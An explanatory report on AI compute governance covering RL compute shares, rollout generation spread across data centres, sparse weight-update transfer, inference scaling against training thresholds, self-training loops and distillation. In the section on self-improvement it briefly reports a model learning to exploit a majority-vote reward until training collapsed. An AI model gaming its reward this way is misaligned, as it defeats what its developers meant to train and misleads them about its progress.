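Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds the same number of points for a given model. Models that predicted human games better after pretraining started from a higher level, and models that had seen more games gained more points from each tenfold increase. This rule implies that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grows with the budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million.

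Shen and colleagues found that pretraining affected level and slope in the same way in a billion-parameter language model they trained on mathematics, but they didn't test the best split for that model. Their largest simulated budget, 10^21 FLOP, is also 100,000 times smaller than 10^26, so the percentages are weak evidence about frontier models. The direction of the trend may not hold either. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a mathematical treatment of a simplified pipeline, pretraining takes the largest share, and the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the budget and then falls.

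Larger runs may also rely more on generation. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) recommends covering more problems in short runs and making more attempts at each problem as runs get longer, though the best settings depend on the base model.

Reinforcement learning will probably remain a large part of training without displacing pretraining. A developer that already uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining can no longer scale up reinforcement learning without a large increase in total compute, and developers are still investing in new base models. Cursor, despite its 85%, is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times the total compute. If Ord is right about the returns on reinforcement learning, some of the money will instead go into longer answers for users, which also require inference.

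### Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess from self-play, with no human games to imitate. That doesn't yet work for language models. A model with random weights writes random tokens, so practically none of its attempts at a programming task would succeed, and when every rollout scores zero, the trainer has nothing to reinforce. Shen and colleagues found that even when a model was partly pretrained, extra reinforcement learning didn't make up for the weaker base.

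The two-stage division may become less strict. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compared the usual sequence with a unified method on small puzzle-solving models. The unified method did better at the smaller and larger budgets. At budgets in between, the usual sequence was competitive on familiar kinds of puzzle. It is unknown whether these results carry over to large language models.

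For now, large-scale reinforcement learning has to start from a pretrained model, and pretraining still works best on a single large cluster. But the same developer needn't do both, since some companies publish their base models. One base can also support many later runs. DeepSeek trained specialists in six fields from a single base for V3.2, and Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same Moonshot model. A monitor who had recorded Moonshot's pretraining run would have known that a capable base model existed, but not that another company would later put several times as much compute into it.

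## Can rollouts be generated at many separate sites?

Rollouts can be generated at many separate sites. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor generated them for a trillion-parameter model in the United States and Europe at the same time. Research groups have done the same with smaller models on rented servers, gaming cards and Macs. This works because generators don't have to exchange data with one another. Each one receives new weights and tasks and sends back text with scores, so the links between sites can be thousands of times slower than those inside a pretraining cluster.

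### What has to cross the link

*Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter* (Nan Jiang, 2026) describes the approach of Modal, a company that rents out computing capacity. The unit that can move to another site is a "serving island", a server or small group of servers that holds one complete copy of the model. Chips inside an island exchange data constantly, as they do whenever they run a large model, but islands don't need to exchange data with each other.

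At four bits per parameter, a full copy of a trillion-parameter model is 500 GB, which is also Jiang's figure for a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi. If the trainer publishes new weights every ten minutes, each site would have to receive data at 6.7 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) to get a full copy in that time. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts typical links between regions and cloud providers at 1–10 Gbit/s, so this would be difficult in many places.

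The trainer doesn't have to send a full copy, because most weights look the same to the generators after an update as before it. It can send a list of changes instead:

size of update ≈ parameters × share changed × (bytes per new value + bytes per position)

In a test at Modal with a smaller model, about 0.5% of the weights changed at each step. If each change takes half a byte for the new value and about one byte for its position, updating 0.5% of a trillion weights takes 7.5 GB, and updating 1% takes 15 GB. Jiang's example is a 500 MB update, which by the same formula could change only about 0.03% of the weights.

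The rollouts that come back are smaller still. A token takes four bytes and its probability another four, so a rollout of 10,000 tokens is 80 kB, and a batch of 4,096 is about 330 MB. In pretraining, a site must exchange gradients for every parameter at every step, which is 2 TB at two bytes per gradient. The table assumes a pretraining step of ten seconds, which is slow.

| What crosses the link | Size | How often | Average rate |
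|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients in pretraining | 2 TB | 10 seconds | 1,600 Gbit/s |
| Full copy of the weights | 500 GB | 10 minutes | 6.7 Gbit/s |
| Changed weights only | 7.5 GB | 10 minutes | 0.1 Gbit/s |
| A batch of rollouts | 0.33 GB | 10 minutes | 0.004 Gbit/s |

The figure in the last row can be much larger for some models. Composer 2 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of the many sub-networks, or experts, in each layer. Tiny rounding differences can make the trainer pick different experts than the generator did, which adds noise to the learning. Cursor's generators therefore also send back a record of the experts used for each token. With eight experts in each of 60 layers and two bytes per choice, that would add 960 bytes per token, or 9.6 MB per rollout. A batch of 4,096 rollouts would then come to about 39 GB, more than the update sent in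 the other direction. The average rate would still be 0.5 Gbit/s for all the sites together, about 3,000 times less than the rate for gradients.

Measured updates vary in size by more than a factor of ten. Cursor's was "a handful of gigabytes" for a model with 1.04 trillion parameters. Baseten, a company that hosts models, compared two versions of the open model GLM-5.3 and reduced the update from 717 GiB to 1.55 GiB, since only 0.09% of the values differed. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* gives an average of 20.3 GiB for a 1,024 GiB checkpoint, or about 2%. Fireworks also sends a full copy periodically, but the method still cut its traffic by 94% over 50 steps. Part of the variation probably comes from the number formats, since a coarser format rounds away more small changes.

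### Why so few weights change

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weights used by the generators stayed the same from one training step to the next, in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trace this to rounding. Reinforcement learning adjusts nearly all the weights at every step, with about 99% receiving a non-zero gradient, but each adjustment is only around 0.000003. The trainer records every adjustment in a precise copy of the weights, while the generators use a copy rounded to a 16-bit format called BF16. In that format, a weight has to move by roughly 1/256 of its size before its rounded value changes. A weight of 0.01 must move by about 0.00004, which takes more than ten steps in the same direction.

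A developer could enlarge the steps, but in these tests training became unstable when the steps were only a little larger. So the settings that keep reinforcement learning stable also keep the updates small. Pretraining typically takes steps about a hundred times larger, according to Ruan and colleagues, so the same method would save much less there.

The saving does not reduce accuracy. The update contains the new values themselves, so each generator ends up with exactly the same weights as it would from a full copy. The effect may not hold for every way of training, though. Ruan and colleagues found that 1–3% of weights changed per step in several model families, including one model with 72 billion parameters. But the explanation relies on Adam, the usual algorithm for turning gradients into weight changes. Jiang points out that some developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, have begun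 using another algorithm, Muon, for post-training, and leaves open whether updates stay small with it.

Developers no longer have to build any of this themselves. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* describes the method as an addition to TRL, a widely used open-source training library. NVIDIA's *Remote Sparse-Delta vLLM Refit* documents a version that works through cloud storage, though not yet with 8-bit generator weights. THUDM's *Delta Weight Sync* describes a version intended mainly for running the trainer and generators in different data centres. *SPARSERL-SYNC* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a roughly hundredfold saving with a similar method.

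### How distributed runs compare with a single site

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known early run, which trained a model with 32 billion parameters and sent out full copies of its weights. Prime Intellect controlled the cluster that updated the weights, while volunteers around the world generated rollouts on whatever hardware they had. Relay servers took 14 minutes on average to pass on the 62 GB of weights, and a full batch of checked rollouts was ready 22 to 29 minutes later. The trainer took about 22 minutes for each round of updates and used rollouts generated with weights at least two rounds old, so it was seldom idle.

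The generators performed about 4.5 times as many operations as the trainer, partly because the system discarded any group of rollouts with identical scores and kept generating until it had a full batch of useful ones. This is wasteful in a single cluster, but it suits a network with plenty of volunteers and only one trainer.

Jaghouar and colleagues had no single-site run for comparison, and their finished model was only slightly better than the one they started from, QwQ-32B. Scores rose from 76.6% to 78.8% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and from 66.1% to 67.8% on a programming test, but fell by about two points on following instructions. They attribute the small gains to the extensive reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already undergone. The run shows that the distributed training system works, but it is weak evidence that a distributed run can add much capability.

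*ECHO* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) did include a baseline. Three RTX 5090 gaming cards and three Macs generated rollouts for a trainer running on four A100s, the data-centre chips that preceded the H100. The comparison run used eight A100s in one machine. Models with 4, 7 and 32 billion parameters learned about equally fast per training step and reached about the same scores in both setups. This was an easy test because the generators fetched fresh weights at every step, so they never used stale ones. It also compared progress per step, not per hour. For the largest model, the trainer updated only a small add-on and left the original weights unchanged.

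Its successor, *ECHO-2* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also measured time and cost. It trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on four A100s, with a pool of RTX 5090s that could each download at only 100 megabits per second. With the larger model, a step took about 27 minutes, 8–9% longer than on eight A100s at one site. Reaching the same accuracy cost about a third less, because an RTX 5090 rented for $0.35 an hour and an A100 for $3.06.

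ECHO-2 also comes with a rule for how many generators a distributed run needs. Let T be the time for one training step, R the number of rollouts each step uses, B the time it takes to deliver new weights, and κ (kappa) the number of steps between deliveries. To keep the trainer busy, the generators together must produce rollouts at a rate of at least

κR / (κT − B)

In the worst case, the generators start on a new batch only once new weights have arrived. In one test, delivery took 24 minutes, nearly as long as the 27-minute training step. Sending new weights after every step would then have left the generators three minutes to produce each batch, so they would have had to run nine times as fast as with instant delivery. Sending them every second step would have reduced this to 1.8 times, and every third step to 1.4 times, but the rollouts would have come from older weights. If an update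 is small enough to arrive in one minute, sending it after every step requires only 4% more generating capacity than instant delivery.

Ruan and colleagues tested this combination of small updates and slow links. They trained models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on two to six H100s in the United States, while four to twelve A100s in Canada generated rollouts over a link of at most 1 Gbit/s. For the 8-billion-parameter model, each update shrank from 15.6 GB to 202 MB. Output was 1–9% below that of an ideal single site, which they calculated by replacing the delivery times in their own runs with those of a fast internal network. When they sent full copies instead, output was 59–90% below the ideal. In another test, spreading four generators over Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Iceland lowered output by 14% compared with having all four in Canada.

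The distributed runs also learned equally well. After 800 steps, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 90.6% of problems on one mathematics test, compared with 90.4% for a model whose generators received full copies.

Other groups have used generators that they don't control. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes an open network that pays anyone who contributes valid rollouts for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In each window of about six minutes, participants produced three to four times as many rollouts as the central trainer could use. The most productive participant submitted more than 7,000 per window, while a single A100 running the standard software produced about 128. Miahi and Belilovsky later trained models with 7 billion parameters on the same system over the public internet. Their updates averaged 108 MB instead of 14 GB, and scores in mathematics and programming rose steadily.

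### A production run on two continents

These experiments used small models and at most a few dozen known chips, apart from the volunteers' machines. Cursor's Composer 2, with 1.04 trillion parameters, is much larger. Its training job used AI chips in three regions and ordinary processors in four. After every step, the trainer uploaded the changed weights to cloud storage, and clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded them and rebuilt the model. None of these clusters needed a direct connection to the trainer. Fireworks AI, which ran the generators, quotes a Cursor researcher as saying the run used "3 (sometimes 4) different clusters around the world".

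Composer 2 was a strong model for its time. On Cursor's own programming benchmark, it scored 61.3%, compared with 36.0% for the Kimi model it started from and 63.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Some of the gain over the Kimi model came from further pretraining before the reinforcement learning. Cursor also ran both models on a public test of fixing bugs in several programming languages, where Composer 2 scored 73.7% and the Kimi model 65.1%.

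Composer 2 shows that a developer can distribute rollouts for a very large model, but not how efficient this is. Cursor's account of its infrastructure doesn't give the number of chips or compare the setup with a single site. Fireworks AI claims that a developer doesn't need one giant cluster, but it has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells this kind of service. Ruan and colleagues think Cursor had to use more than one region because no single region had room for the trainer, the generators and all the simulated workplaces.

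Evidence from other large developers is thin. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tool environments spread over several clusters, but the chips generating rollouts may not have been spread out. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test with a trainer in one data centre and generators in another, and says this reflects production settings where the second site has spare inference capacity. The test used a model with 9 billion parameters, 24 chips and a link of 200 Gbit/s per machine, far faster than the links in the other experiments.

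Developers usually spread rollout generation across sites because available chips are scattered and a large connected cluster is hard to get at short notice. Ruan and colleagues found 16 suitable chips from two cloud companies for $26–27 an hour, with a minimum rental of one hour. Tightly connected clusters of the same size cost $32–38 an hour, with a minimum rental of a day or a week. A company that already owns a very large cluster, such as xAI, has less to gain from spreading out, but it could use the same tools if it wanted to hide the work.

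### Generating in bursts

In synchronous training, the loss of one chip can stop all the others until the developer replaces it or restarts from a saved copy. When a generator disappears, the run loses only the rollouts that generator was working on. Ruan and colleagues have each generator claim its tasks for a limited time, two to three times as long as a typical rollout takes. If the results don't arrive in time, the tasks go back into the pool for other generators.

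They tested this on machines that a cloud company rents out cheaply and can take back at any moment. When one of four generators went offline, output fell briefly from about 13,400 tokens per second to 4,700, then recovered to between 11,000 and 12,000 with the remaining three. A replacement joined eight steps later and brought output back to its old level. A generator that returns has to download only the updates it missed. Each update is 202 MB, so a generator could miss about 75 before a full copy of the model became the smaller download.

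Modal's Stitch system handles the same problem with version numbers. Each rollout request lists the acceptable versions of the weights. A small program in front of each server checks the server's version, applies any missing updates, and rejects the request if the server can't catch up. Any compatible server can therefore join for as long as it is available. Fireworks AI likewise adds and removes clusters during a run as capacity and prices change. Cursor's trainer kept running through partial and complete outages of its rollout generators.

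Generation can therefore run in bursts on idle chips, such as a chatbot's servers at night, but this doesn't reduce the total work. If a run needs 10,000 generator chips around the clock for a month, and chips are free for only eight hours a night, the developer needs either 30,000 chips or three months.

The trainer also has to follow the generators' schedule. It can't save up a night's rollouts and work through them during the day, because they would become too stale within a few hours of training. The developer would then have to pause the trainer or give it other work until the evening. Pausing doesn't harm learning, because staleness is measured in updates rather than hours, but it leaves the most tightly connected chips idle. Nobody appears to have published a run that relied on a chatbot's quiet hours to generate rollouts, so the case for doing this rests on how well generators cope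 with interruptions in general.

Interruptions waste more work when tasks are long. If a model spends an hour on a large program and the server becomes unavailable near the end, much of that work can be lost. Cursor dealt with failures by saving snapshots of unfinished rollouts, including the state of the simulated computer the model was using.

### What limits the spread

The size of the model sets a minimum size for a site. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, enough for the 8-billion-parameter model in ECHO-2. A 500 GB model would need at least 16 such cards for its weights alone, and more for the text it is processing. Software can divide a model's layers among several machines, as in ECHO, but then every token must pass through each machine in turn. The practical minimum for a frontier model is probably a server with eight or more data-centre chips. A developer could place such servers in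 many ordinary data centres, but could hardly run the model on volunteers' home computers.

Mixed hardware is also less efficient if the work is divided equally. When Ruan and colleagues gave equal amounts of work to A100s and slower L40s, the A100s spent much of their time waiting. Assigning work in proportion to speed raised output by 26–36%.

Models that learn to use tools need environments to practise in. Cursor gave each rollout its own virtual computer with a browser and a development environment. Each cluster running these virtual computers could manage hundreds of thousands of them and start more than 500 per second. Cursor also ran a copy of its product's back end so that the model could practise with the same tools it would have in use. These environments run mostly on ordinary processors, which are easier to obtain than AI chips, but they add another set of sites to coordinate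 and another place where a rollout can stall.

Distance also makes rollouts staler, and studies disagree about how much this matters. In a preliminary test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that a lag of four steps did no harm. Training with ECHO-2 went normally when the lag was limited to six steps but became unstable when the limit was eleven. In the AuroraRL experiments, even short lags seemed to lower scores on AIME problems, from 73% with a lag of one step to 67% with two and 63% with four. AIME has few problems, so part of this drop may be chance. On an easier mathematics test, the scores differed by less than two points.

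Small updates make this less of an obstacle than it was for INTELLECT-2. Fireworks AI says that a new version of a model reaches all its clusters within a few minutes and takes less than a minute to load. If updates were ten minutes apart, distance would add about one step of lag. A slow link is a greater problem for small models with short answers, where a step may take only a minute. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a setup in which one data-centre chip trained on rollouts from a group of Macs. If new weights reached the Macs late, the trainer had to either sit idle or learn from old data.

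The trainer is the hardest part to split across sites. It has to store the model, its gradients and the optimiser's state, and its chips exchange data at every step. In all the runs described so far, the trainer stayed in one place or on one fast network. Miahi and Belilovsky have begun to loosen this constraint by letting four trainers work separately for up to eight steps before combining their changes, and by sending only the changes large enough to affect the rounded weights. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each trainer sent 1.77 GB per exchange instead of 30.5 GB, and the models learned as well as with full exchanges.

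If the same proportions held for a trillion parameters, each exchange would be about 250 GB. With ten minutes per step, that would need about 0.4 Gbit/s on average, which many data centres could manage. But nobody has shown that the method works at that size, and the trainers couldn't go much longer between exchanges without making the rollouts too stale. Each trainer would still need a complete copy of the model and a tightly connected cluster to update it. A developer could split one large trainer into several smaller ones this way, but could not spread them as widely as the generators.

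## Can synthetic data or longer thinking replace a larger pretraining run?

Synthetic data and longer thinking can each replace part of a larger pretraining run. On many tests, a model that thinks longer can match one trained with about ten times as much compute, but it needs the extra thinking for every answer. Synthetic data can train some of that gain into the model's weights, although in published experiments the improvement tends to level off. Starting from a model that another company trained saves the most compute, but it still depends on somebody's large pretraining run.

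Toby Ord's February 2025 essay for Forethought distinguishes two ways to use extra inference. A developer can use it at deployment, by having the finished model think longer about each request, or within training, by having a model think at length about many tasks and then training a model on the results.

Extra inference at deployment makes training compute, which a rule can refer to, a weaker guide to what a model can do. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference as usual and performs like one trained with 10^27. Inference during training counts towards the training total, but a company may keep the resulting model to itself for some time, and outsiders may not learn how capable it is. Ord first argued that inference at deployment could break governance by training-compute thresholds. Eight months later, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*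 (2025), Ord wrote only that it complicates them, partly because the most capable models will probably still be trained with a great deal of compute.

### What longer thinking can save

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) uses public data to test the argument about deployment. Ruiloba Portilla did the work as part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Longer thinking could be a way around such a ban.

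The data combine test results from Artificial Analysis, a firm that records how many tokens each model writes, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. They cover four tests: graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), the AIME mathematics competition, very hard questions from many fields, and reasoning over long documents. For each test, Ruiloba Portilla grouped the results into eight bands by number of tokens, averaged the ten best scores in each band, and drew separate curves for models with different amounts of training compute.

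The main estimate comes from a single reading of one graph. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the whole test, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires increasing inference by a factor of about 10^1.4, or 25, but the two token counts give a factor of 14, or 10^1.16.

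A count of tokens also overstates the extra computation, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and needs fewer operations per token. If a developer scales the model and its data in equal proportion, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third of the parameters. In that case, 14–25 times as many tokens would take only 5–8 times as many operations.

Among models released in each half-year, scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and most kept improving up to a larger number, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend. The plateau is weaker evidence than it seems, because each curve joins results from different models. A model that writes far more than the others may just be wordy, and its score doesn't show what the best model could do with as many tokens. Ord accepts that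 current methods often plateau, but points out that OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

Comparing gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, avoids some of this difficulty. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train but uses only about 40% more parameters per token. It scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. But on tau2-bench, which tests the use of software tools in customer service, the smaller model gained more.

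The larger model tended to have this advantage on harder tests. If this pattern is general, then for the hardest tasks, which probably matter most for safety, longer thinking is a poor substitute for a larger pretraining run. But Ruiloba Portilla calculated each model's gain from only two settings, low and high effort, so an error in one score could change the ratio considerably.

The wider analysis has similar limits. Few models have public results at several token budgets, the training compute of most closed models is known only from outside estimates, and most of the tests have answers that are easy to mark. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, in which a model makes many separate attempts at a task and keeps the best.

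Repeated sampling may offer the largest savings. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson studied it, along with several other techniques, in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023). They estimated what a developer could save on different kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Saving in training compute | Increase in compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | about 10 times | 10–100 times |
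| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning | about 100 times | 100–1,000 times |
| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check | 1,000–10,000 times | 100,000–1,000,000 times |

A check that takes little compute helps so much because only one attempt has to succeed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^k, or 63% for 100 attempts and 99% for 500. An automatic check then picks out the successful one. Without a check, the developer has to guess which attempts are good, and more attempts eventually stop helping. For programming problems where a model could submit only ten answers, Villalobos and Atkinson found that making up for 10 times less training compute took 10^1.45 times more inference compute, which is close to Ruiloba Portilla's figure.

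Villalobos and Atkinson expect few economically important tasks to have results that are this easy to check, but they name hacking as a possible example. They also have low confidence in the largest savings, which come from extrapolating a curve to twice the range of the data. On an easier set of mathematics problems, the gains from extra attempts ran out.

The studies roughly agree with Ord about how much inference compute it takes to replace training compute. If replacing a factor of 10 in training takes a factor of 10^1.4 in inference, replacing a factor of 1,000 would take about 16,000, compared with 10,000 in his example. The disagreement is about whether a model can make good use of that much inference. Villalobos and Atkinson expect combined techniques to save a factor of 100–1,000 at most when answers are hard to check, and Ruiloba Portilla's estimate covers only a factor of 10.

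### The extra cost returns with every answer

For a model with N parameters and D training tokens that writes t tokens over its lifetime, and leaving out post-training,

total compute ≈ 6ND + 2Nt

Only the compute used to answer questions grows with use. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters, trained with 10^25 FLOP, answers a typical question in 1,000 tokens, which takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP. A model with a third of the parameters, trained with 10^24 FLOP, might need 25,000 tokens, or 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP. The smaller training run saves 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the longer answers use up this saving after about 6.5 billion questions. Villalobos and Atkinson assumed 300 million questions a day for a popular service in 2023. At that rate, the saving would last about three weeks.

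The service would also need eight times as many chips. If H100s generate text at 5% of their top speed, answering 300 million questions a day would take about 110,000 of them with the smaller model and 14,000 with the larger one. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, a developer with a given number of chips can use a new model for only 1% as many tasks on the day of release.

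A company with hundreds of millions of users therefore has good reason to keep training on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* gives an example in which a developer that splits its compute evenly between training and inference can double its output by doubling either one, though only within a limited range. Many developers already use more training compute than they need to, because training a smaller model on more text makes it cheaper to run. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models have been shrinking by about 40% a year relative to the size that would minimise training compute.

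The calculation is different for someone who needs only a few valuable answers. In the example above, a million questions would add about 1.4 × 10^21 operations, or 0.02% of what the smaller training run saved. Villalobos and Atkinson expected AI companies to use this extra inference for their own research. Ord notes that it could also help someone who has stolen a model and wants information about chemical or biological weapons, because it would make more models capable enough. None of these users needs a large fleet of their own, and the world's inference capacity available to them is growing. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

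### Training on filtered answers

A developer can avoid repeating the same long thinking by training the model to give the better answer straight away. The model first generates many attempts at many tasks, using long reasoning or search. A filter removes the bad attempts, the developer trains a model on the rest, and the improved model begins the next round. This process is called iterated distillation and amplification because extra inference amplifies what the model can do and training distils the result into its weights.

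AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from DeepMind, is the classic example. Its neural network estimated from a board position which moves a skilled player would choose and who was likely to win. During training, a search algorithm ran the network thousands of times to look several moves ahead, and the program played much better with this search than with the network alone. DeepMind had this stronger version play 25,000 games against itself, then trained the network to predict the moves the search chose and the winners of the games. Ord calculates that DeepMind repeated this cycle about 1,160 times.

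After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was better than the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it was rated 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. But it still needed search to play at that level. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, which is professional level but well below the 3,739 of the program that beat Lee.

In Go, the rules settle who won, and looking ahead reliably improves play. Language models often have neither advantage, so it is critical to filter well when choosing which of their attempts to train on. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several filters, such as keeping attempts with the correct final answer, keeping answers that most attempts agree on, or letting the model judge its own work. The last option risks amplifying the model's existing biases.

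Language models can improve by training on exercises they write themselves when an exact check is available. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model wrote short programs as exercises, an interpreter ran them to find the true outputs, and the model trained on predicting those outputs. Its accuracy on a new exam roughly doubled.

But such gains may not reflect new abilities. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) tested this with a small language for transforming text strings, again with an exact interpreter. Self-training helped when the model had few attempts at each problem, but when both models had a great many attempts, the original model did better than the trained one in every training run. Training made solutions easier to find, but the original model could already find them with enough attempts.

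If this holds more widely, self-training reduces the inference a model needs but doesn't raise the limit of what it can do. By contrast, Epoch AI thinks reinforcement learning adds abilities that no amount of extra thinking could provide. An experiment with a toy language can't show which view is right for frontier models.

Weaker filters cause further trouble. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on their own output reliably improve on the original, then level off below what they could have reached with correct answers from outside. When the reward was the majority vote among a model's own answers, long training ended in sudden collapse because the model learned to exploit the reward. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), models level off because they have learned what their data can teach them. More training then mainly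 reinforces what they already do, and earlier studies found that their answers become less varied.

Ord wrote in October 2025 that no AI company had yet been seen to use the full loop successfully for language models. DeepSeek trains specialist models with reinforcement learning and merges them by distillation, which resembles a single round of the loop, whereas AlphaGo Zero went through a thousand. A company that had got further than DeepSeek might not announce it.

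Even a few rounds could be hard to observe, because this kind of generation is easier to spread out than reinforcement learning. Rollouts become stale within hours, but a developer can store filtered text for months before training on it. The generators also don't need new weights every few minutes. The Allen Institute generated Olmo 3's synthetic data in one state and trained the models in another.

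The filter determines how much of the work happens in generation. If the model that writes the data is the same size as the one that learns from it, and training uses each remaining token once, then

generation compute / training compute = 1 / (3 × share of tokens kept)

If the filter keeps a tenth of the tokens, generation takes 3.3 times as many operations as training, and a monitor who saw only the training would miss 77% of the total. If it keeps one token in a hundred, the monitor would miss 97%. But when a developer uses synthetic data to pretrain a new base model, that run can be as large as any other pretraining run. Ord sees this use mainly as a way to keep pretraining growing when good human-written text runs short.

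Falling inference prices make all of this more affordable. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's combined index falls by a factor of 73 a year. The estimate is very sensitive to method. A different way of averaging gives a factor of 32,000, which drops to 27 without one group of outliers. Epoch AI suggests a slower fall, by a factor of 5–10 a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on a set of difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million, at about a third of the cost.

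Even if the cost fell by a factor of five a year, a set of reasoning examples that costs $10 million today would cost $400,000 in two years. Some of the fall comes from smaller models and shorter answers, which also reduce the number of chips a monitor might notice. The rest comes from cheaper hardware or lower profit margins, which don't change the number of operations. Epoch AI also warns that small distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, so the true fall may be slower. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the conditions for the loop are in place but that the data can't show whether any company is running it.

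### Starting from someone else's model

A developer doesn't need to have trained the model it starts from. It can download one with open weights, or use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of another. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that distillation in this sense is a kind of synthetic data. In the original, narrower technique, the student model learned to match the teacher model's probabilities.

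A developer that starts from open weights can get close to the frontier if it adds enough training of its own. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, nearly matched GPT-5.4 on Cursor's own benchmark. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* describes other Western companies building products on Chinese open models. It also reports that the American company Thinking Machines pretrained its own model, Inkling, but used data from Kimi K2.5 to start its fine-tuning. These examples show that companies find open models useful, but only Composer 2's result measures how far a developer can get by starting from one.

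There are more measurements for distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained on its output:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

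About 4 billion tokens are enough for this kind of distillation. One pass over them takes 8 × 10^20 FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter student, about 1/5,000 of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1. But the students were versions of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had already pretrained. The students also did much better on MATH, an easier test, than on the other two.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) found a similar gap between easy and hard tests with a weaker student model. After training on reasoning from commercial frontier models, the 3-billion-parameter student rose from under 1% to 52–55% on school-level word problems. On the harder MATH problems it reached only 12–16%, compared with 11% after training on questions and answers alone.

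Distillation also works for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. In *ActionOPD* (2026), students with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained an average of 3.3–6.9 points on benchmarks they hadn't trained on. Both a stronger teacher and a larger student improved the results. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a model with 9 billion parameters consulted a teacher while practising and came within 0.3 points of a larger model from the same generation. A method that scored the student's own attempts did 4.4 points better than imitating the teacher's answers. That method requires the student to generate rollouts, so this kind of distillation is itself inference-heavy training.

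Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a company reach a similar range of abilities with several times less compute. That would narrow a tenfold compute disadvantage but not remove it. Distillation would help a company catch up with the frontier, but not overtake it.

Companies have collected far more data than these experiments used. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Anthropic adds that fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected produced significant gains in its own research.

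People disagree about how much distillation contributed to the finished models. *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a US advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy but doesn't measure its effect. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teacher models for DeepSeek-R1 and V3, though both came out months after R1.

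Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that distillation mainly supplies examples for early fine-tuning, typically about a million prompts, and matters less as developers do more reinforcement learning. He thinks Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late to influence Moonshot's Kimi K3, but the three agencies state that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of Fable 5 data. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, likewise calls distillation a good head start but not the main source of Chinese companies' progress. The experiments fit this view better than the agencies' claim, although the experiments used much smaller models and much less data.

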